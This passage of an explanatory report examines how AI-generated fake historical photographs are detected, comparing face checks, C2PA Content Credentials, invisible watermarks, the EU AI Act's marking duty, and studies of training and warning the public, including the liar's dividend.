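The check is easier when the picture shows a well-known person. Williams (2025), in *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, used both dated photographs and visible faults:

| Supposed photograph | Comparison with genuine photographs | Visible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Prince Philip, aged 18, with Princess Elizabeth in 1939 | Philip had a full head of hair at 18, but the man in the picture is balding | Lighting and composition too perfect |
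| Anne Frank at her desk in 1941 | She looked very different that year | Too clear for its age |
| The Beatles recording in April 1966 | The band looked quite different that month | Misspelt song title on a microphone |
| Prisoners after the liberation of Auschwitz | The real prisoners did not look so well fed and well clothed | Arms in impossible positions |

The comparisons are better evidence than most of the faults. Sharpness is weak evidence that a picture is fake, because many photographers in the 1930s and 1940s used large negatives that recorded very fine detail. Misspelt lettering was a useful clue in January 2025, but Wu and colleagues report that the makers of current generators advertise accurate text in many languages. Mistakes still occur, and DW found the words "Momemnt of Explosion" on a fake surveillance video of the Chernobyl disaster.

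Forgers can get a fake past a face comparison by giving the generator a real photograph of the person from the right year. Checking which institution holds the picture, and when and where it was first published, then matters more than the likeness.

### Signed records for new pictures

Content Credentials are an attempt to give new pictures a documented history from the start. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe. A camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to the file:

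1. The software calculates a hash, a number that depends on the contents of the file.
2. It writes a manifest with the hash and statements about the file, such as which program made it and whether AI was involved.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the signer.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key.

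As a toy example, suppose a picture has three pixels with the values 100, 150 and 200. The software multiplies each value by its position and adds the results, which gives 100 + 300 + 600 = 1,000. It divides the total by 31 and keeps the remainder, 8, as the hash. To sign the hash, it raises 8 to the power of 7, which is the private key, and divides the result by 33. The remainder, 2, is the signature.

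To check the signature, 2, a viewer's software raises it to the power of the public exponent, 3, and gets 8, the same as the hash. If someone changes the middle pixel to 151, the hash becomes 10 and no longer matches. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys are far too large for that. SHA-256, a common hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so in practice nobody can alter a picture and keep the same hash.

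The edit history is a series of manifests. If a picture editor crops a signed photograph and exports it, the editing program adds a new manifest to the one from the camera. C2PA recommends adding a manifest at significant events, such as creation or export, and not after every small change. The history therefore lists saved versions and doesn't record every step of the editor's work.

If someone alters the file with a program that doesn't support the standard, the old hash no longer matches, which shows that the file changed but not how. Someone can also remove all the manifests, edit the picture and sign it again, so that its recorded history starts with the false version.

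A valid signature shows that a particular signer made certain statements about this exact file. Viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer, and the record can't prove that the event happened, as Wu and colleagues stress. If someone points a signing camera at a printed deepfake of a 1940s street, the manifest will correctly record that a camera took the picture.

### Invisible watermarks

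An invisible watermark is a signal spread through an image's pixels. The best known is Google's SynthID. Wu and colleagues list it as a feature of Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5. ChatGPT Images 2.5 also attaches Content Credentials.

A simple watermark illustrates the principle, though commercial systems are much more sophisticated. The software randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel and keeps this pattern secret. It then adds each value to the pixel's brightness, which runs from 0 to 255, so the change is too small to notice.

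To look for the mark, a program subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by the secret pattern's value at that pixel, and averages the products to get a score. The score is about 1 for a marked picture and close to 0 for an unmarked one, because without the mark the positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the picture has a million pixels and their brightness has a standard deviation of 50, the score of an unmarked picture typically differs from 0 by only 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05. A score of 1 is 20 times as large, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

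A screenshot removes Content Credentials, but a watermark can survive it because the signal is in the pixels. Cropping or resizing the picture would break this simple version, since the pattern would no longer line up. The public also can't read a secret pattern without a tool from the company that uses it.

A watermark shows that a particular kind of AI tool produced or processed a file, but it does not prove that an old photograph is fake. If someone used an AI tool to repair scratches on a genuine wartime portrait, the repaired file could carry the same watermark as a portrait of an invented soldier. The original would still be genuine, though the tool may have changed the face in the repaired copy.

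### Why a missing mark proves nothing

| | If it is present and valid | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Who signed the file and what they stated about it | Nothing about whether a camera or AI made the picture |
| Watermark | A tool that uses this watermark made or processed the file | Nothing about whether another tool made it |

Almost every photograph taken before the 2020s lacks both Content Credentials and a watermark, as do most scans of old prints. A picture can also lose its Content Credentials when a social media platform re-encodes it, or when someone converts the file or takes a screenshot. DW reports that people often remove watermarks too.

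Some AI-generated pictures never had a mark, for example because someone made them with a downloaded model, outside the company's controls. Checks for a mark can also give conflicting results, as the two SynthID checks on the White House's altered arrest photograph did.

A rule of trusting only signed pictures would exclude nearly all twentieth-century photographs. It would also favour a forger who signs a new fake over an archive that hasn't signed its genuine scans.

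### Can archives sign their scans?

Archives can sign their scans in principle, but the work is at an early stage. The Library of Congress has run a working group on Content Credentials for governments, libraries, archives and museums since January 2025. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists the group's questions, including how to certify that an online copy is accurate and complete, and how to link it to the original. In 2026 the group was still developing recommendations, according to NDF, a New Zealand organisation for digital heritage.

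*2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) describes one of the more detailed plans, from Northwestern University's library. Each file would record the library's name, the title, date, creator and format of the original, its place in the collection, and a permanent identifier that leads to the full catalogue entry. Someone who found the picture on social media could trace it to the library without a reverse image search. The library had not yet tested signing when the report came out in December.

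Many archives use servers that make a new crop or size whenever a reader asks for one. Each copy is a new file with a new hash, so a signature on the master scan doesn't match it. The library is considering whether to embed the record in the files that people download or store it separately and link to it. Separate storage lets staff correct a date or a name later, but it works only if the library keeps the records available.

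Zellner and colleagues also mention that cultural institutions have been wary of the standard because of its close ties to Adobe, but recommend using it anyway because the tools exist and many organisations already support it.

A signed scan would show that the library issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the print was genuine when it reached the library. Signing would still have helped against the Facebook page that replaced Auschwitz portraits, because anyone with access to the signed copy could have confirmed which version came from the Memorial.

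### The EU's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on the output of new AI systems. An amendment from the summer of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 (Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin' to Me*), so the duty now covers them too. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

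A voluntary code of practice generally calls for providers to mark content in several layers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). If a website strips out the signed record, for example, a watermark may survive. But common technical standards were still unfinished when the extension ended, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026).

These rules apply to the companies that provide AI systems. A content farm that publishes invented photographs of camp prisoners for profit would probably fall under the separate duty to label deepfakes, if EU law applies to it. Readers won't see a machine-readable mark unless a website or app checks for it and displays a label, which may or may not change what they believe.

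Companies also don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026, although the European Commission recommends this where technically feasible, as the law firm Cobalt explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The invented Holocaust pictures of 2025 can therefore keep circulating without a mark.

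## Do training and warnings help the public?

Training can make people better at recognising generated faces, at least soon afterwards and for the generators it covers. It often makes them more suspicious of genuine photographs too, and general warnings about deepfakes may do little more than increase that suspicion.

### Five minutes on artefacts

Gray and colleagues tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 people with ordinary ability to recognise faces. The generated faces came from StyleGAN3 and the photographs from FFHQ.

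Some participants had about five minutes of training before the test. They saw six generated faces with the faults pointed out, judged ten practice faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and then saw the six faulty faces again. Separate groups took the test without training.

In the first task, people saw one face at a time for up to ten seconds and answered "real" or "not real". The false-alarm rates in the table come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

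| Group | Generated faces caught | Photographs called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ability, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | +0.34 |
| Ordinary ability, trained | 51% | 49% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 39% | 0.02 | +0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

A second untrained group of ordinary ability, from the laboratory's own list of volunteers, did about as badly as the first (30% caught, d′ = −0.47). Untrained ordinary viewers tended to mistake the two kinds of face for each other, and training only brought them up to chance. Training helped super-recognisers by a similar amount, but they started from a higher level and ended clearly above chance. Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognisers were probably using clues other than artefacts before the training.

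In the second task, people had to pick the generated face from a side-by-side pair, so general suspicion couldn't help them. The gains were smaller:

| Group | Correct without training | Correct with training | d′ without training | d′ with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ability | 42% | 48% | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Super-recognisers | 54% | 64% | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Trained people also took longer to answer. In the first task, ordinary viewers typically took 1.6 seconds without training and 3.0 seconds with it. Slower trained viewers tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.32), so part of the benefit may come from looking more carefully.

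Everyone took the test straight after the training. Meike Ramon, an expert on face processing who reviewed the study, told the journal that it therefore couldn't show a lasting effect. She also pointed out that measuring how much training helps an individual would require testing the same person before and after it.

### Seeing better and doubting more

Recall among ordinary viewers rose by 20 percentage points in the first task. Part of that rise came from better discrimination (d′) and part from a greater readiness to answer "not real" (c). The formulas for d′ and c give a rough idea of what each change would have done alone:

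| Change from the untrained group | Generated faces caught | Photographs called fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 46% |
| More suspicion only | 40% | 60% |
| Better discrimination only | 35% | 38% |
| Both | 49% | 51% |

These figures differ slightly from the measured ones because d′ and c are averages over individuals. By this estimate, suspicion contributed more to recall than better discrimination did. If discrimination hadn't improved too, suspicion would also have made people call many more real photographs fake.

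An earlier experiment shows a similar mixture. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) showed StyleGAN2 faces and FFHQ photographs to 280 people in four groups. One group first looked at 20 labelled fakes. Two groups read a list of ten signs of a fake, such as mismatched earrings and distorted backgrounds, and one of these also saw a reminder under every picture. The values of d′ and c below are estimated from the percentages.

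| Group | Generated faces caught | Photographs called fake | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 52% | 32% | 60% | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Labelled examples | 62% | 40% | 61% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Advice | 62% | 34% | 64% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Advice with reminders | 69% | 40% | 64% | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. The labelled examples seem only to have made people more suspicious, while the advice may also have made them slightly better at telling fakes from photographs. As signs of a fake, people most often mentioned accessories that didn't make sense, but they did so almost as often when they wrongly called a photograph fake as when they correctly spotted a fake. Mismatched earrings and strange clothing fabric were much better guides, though people mentioned them less often.

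The clearest evidence that training makes people more suspicious comes from preliminary results in *AI Synthesised Faces* (McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor, 2025). Participants judged photographs, GAN faces and diffusion faces. Accuracy was 62% with training and 55% without. But d′, which measures the ability to tell real faces from generated ones, was 0.34 with training and 0.26 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Response bias, c, fell from 0.01 without training to −0.56 with it, meaning that trained participants were more inclined to call a face generated.

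The mix of pictures can explain why accuracy rose without a clear improvement in participants' ability to tell generated faces from real ones. The published figures fit a test in which about two thirds of the faces were generated, so answering "AI" more often would have raised the score. The figures also imply that trained participants labelled about 65% of the real photographs as AI, compared with 44% for untrained participants.

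At these rates, in a news feed where 50 of 1,000 faces are generated, a trained viewer would catch about 11 more fakes than an untrained one but wrongly reject nearly 200 more photographs.

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) also used both GAN and diffusion faces in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*. Their 184 participants judged some faces, then had either training or a coffee break, and then judged more. The trained group did moderately better afterwards, mostly by catching more generated faces, but it mistook more photographs for generated faces than the other group did.

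### Learning from the whole face

Dawel, George and colleagues at the Australian National University tried instead to improve how people use their overall impressions. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), they trained 45 people with StyleGAN3 faces. The participants rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.

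The researchers told participants which faces were generated but not how the six qualities differed between real and generated faces, so participants had to learn the differences from the examples. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Miller and colleagues had found that untrained viewers misread some of these differences.

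Before and after the training, people picked the one generated face from a group of three, none of which had appeared in the training. Their average score rose from 40% to 80% (guessing would give 33%), according to *People can learn to spot AI faces*, an article by four of the researchers. Under the usual assumptions, those scores correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.2 to about 1.7, a much larger gain than Gray and colleagues found with the same generator. Every participant improved, and people's confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

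The ANU training took up to an hour instead of five minutes and included many more examples, so its results don't prove that overall impressions are easier to teach than artefacts. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation for the improvement. It is still unclear how much the six ratings added to the effect of seeing 100 labelled faces. Seeing 20 labelled faces did little for Bray and colleagues' participants, but seeing 100 might do more.

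A team in a second country, Canada, replicated the result. Accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour of training, according to UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*. The training also worked online.

Dawel and colleagues had not yet established how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to other generators. The university's July 2026 announcement, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, describes both as further work.

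The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024), which tested a different programme that combines instructions about useful features with practice on examples. In four experiments with 661 people, trained participants could tell StyleGAN2 faces from photographs better than chance, while untrained participants did worse than chance. Two of the experiments used a shorter version of the training and retested people after 20 days, when they still scored above chance. The retests also used StyleGAN2 faces, so they don't show whether the training works on other generators.

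### Training with diffusion images

Two other experiments used pictures from diffusion models and included whole scenes as well as faces. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans:

| Lesson | Generated images caught | Photographs accepted |
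|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% |
| Tips with example pictures | 74% | 80% |
| A game of finding the error | 66% | 81% |
| Ten practice pictures with feedback | 60% | 84% |
| An explanation of how image generators work | 64% | 84% |

Only the written tips and the illustrated tips significantly increased the share of fakes people caught. Knowing how a generator works, or practising on ten pictures, made no clear difference. After two weeks, people who had seen the illustrated tips caught 68% of the fakes, compared with 64% for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance.

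Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons didn't make people more suspicious of photographs, but their test was inconclusive. People shown the illustrated tips accepted photographs as real 4 percentage points less often, and the data are compatible with a true fall of about 9 points. The share of fakes they identified rose by more than the measured fall, so they probably also became somewhat better at telling fakes from photographs.

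Professionals may have more reason to learn than the public. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture that showed a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. The rail operator stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. They taught 32 US intelligence analysts about five kinds of fault in a 30-minute lesson with 50 generated images and seven photographs.

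Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 others afterwards. Half of them started with set A and half with set B:

| Group | Correct before the lesson | Correct afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A first | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Set B first | 68% | 78% | +10 |

Kamali and colleagues report a training effect of 9 percentage points, the difference between the two groups' changes. But both groups had the lesson, so this difference mostly reflects how hard the two image sets were. The average of the two changes, about 5.5 points, is a better estimate. The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that most of the improvement came from accepting photographs as real. Averaging the two groups gives a rise of about 8 points for generated images and 3 points for photographs.

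The main result is still encouraging. In a separate analysis, d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant change in bias, so the analysts improved without becoming much more suspicious. The photographs in the lesson may have helped by showing that blur and compression can cause odd details in genuine pictures too. But no group of analysts took both tests without the lesson, so practice may explain some of the gain.

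### Why advice about artefacts expires

A list of artefacts describes the faults of particular generators at a particular time. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that a software update or a different prompt can remove these faults. Forgers can also discard any picture with an obvious fault, so the fakes that people most need to recognise are the least likely to contain the faults people were taught to look for.

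Research on passport fraud shows how much this kind of training depends on visible faults in the images. A morphed photograph blends two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Gray and colleagues describe one experiment in which people learned to spot morphs with blurred hair and jawlines. In another, the researchers removed those faults, and training people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, had no effect.

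Outdated advice can also do harm. Someone who has been told that generators can't draw hands may accept a fake because its hands look right, and someone told that odd lettering means AI may reject a real photograph of a badly painted sign. It is safer to advise people that a definite fault is a reason to investigate, and that the absence of one isn't evidence either way.

Dawel and colleagues argue that overall impressions may be a more durable guide, because generators tend to favour what is typical in their training pictures. This is plausible but unproven. In a study by Ivory and colleagues, viewers thought Adobe Firefly's faces would stand out slightly more in a crowd than real ones, so teaching people that generated faces are forgettable could mislead them about that generator. A forger can also ask a generator for less typical features, such as an asymmetrical face or a broken nose.

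### General warnings

People who read a general warning learn that convincing fakes exist, but not how to recognise them. Köbis and colleagues found that reading about the harm deepfakes can do didn't improve people's accuracy in detecting them. If a warning makes people more suspicious without making them better at telling fakes from genuine recordings, they will reject more of both.

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments with political videos. People who had read about deepfakes were no better at spotting manipulated videos, but they were more likely to believe that whatever they watched was fake, even when it was genuine.

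Deepfakes can also create doubt. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the complete video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice, and others saw shortened versions without that explanation. The shortened versions were more likely to leave people unsure than to convince them, and the complete version left fewer people unsure. Those who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less. Explaining a particular fake may therefore reduce confusion, even if a general warning increases it.

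Wider media-literacy campaigns have had mixed results. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true from false news by 26.5%. The benefit faded with time, and the tips didn't help a group of people who rarely used social media. Kamali and colleagues also cite research in which searching online for a false story made people more likely to believe it. Telling the public to "check the source" may therefore achieve little unless people also learn which search results to trust.

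### Labels and belief

A label on a particular fake avoids some of these problems, because it tells viewers which picture to doubt. But the fake may still influence them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments with 673 people in total, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake.

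Most participants still relied on the confession when they answered questions about the person's guilt. This was true even of people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky note that their framing of the task could explain part of the result. If researchers show people a video and then ask about its contents, people may assume they are supposed to use it.

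In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. They tested labels that described how the image was made and labels that warned it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but those that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

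The two studies are compatible because a label can make a claim less believable on average without cancelling the picture's effect. The label's wording also matters because "made with AI" doesn't mean "false". An AI-generated illustration can accompany a true story.

Mitrevska and colleagues mention an experiment that presented real photographs of faces as either authentic or AI-generated. Smiles made less of an impression when people believed that AI had made them, while responses to angry faces didn't change. A detector that wrongly flags a real photograph could therefore affect how viewers see the person in it, as well as whether they believe the picture is real.

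In experiments, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the false ones without a warning. They called this the implied truth effect. If it also applies to pictures, labelling only some deepfakes could make the others more convincing.

### The liar's dividend

If people know that any recording could be fake, someone caught on a genuine one can claim it was faked. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*. They warned that it could grow as the public learns more about the technology, so an awareness campaign might help dishonest politicians.

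Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real political scandal and then read a response the researchers had written for the politician. Some responses claimed the story was false and stressed how hard it is to know what to believe. Others blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

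Both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing, but they were largely ineffective when people had watched a video of it. The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media in general.

The result for video is compatible with Ternovski and colleagues' finding that warnings make people doubt genuine videos, because the two teams measured different things. Viewers may suspect that a video is fake and still think less of the politician in it, just as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants relied on a confession they knew was false.

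Schiff and colleagues first published their results in 2024, before Veo 3 and Sora 2 made it easy to generate a whole video with matching speech. Denying that a video is real may have become more believable since then. Denials may also be more effective against an audio recording, which is harder to check, or a blurred clip with no witnesses to confirm it.

A denial is much weaker when independent evidence contradicts it. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. President Trump told reporters that it was probably AI-generated and that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. But his press office had already treated the video as genuine and explained that a contractor was doing maintenance.
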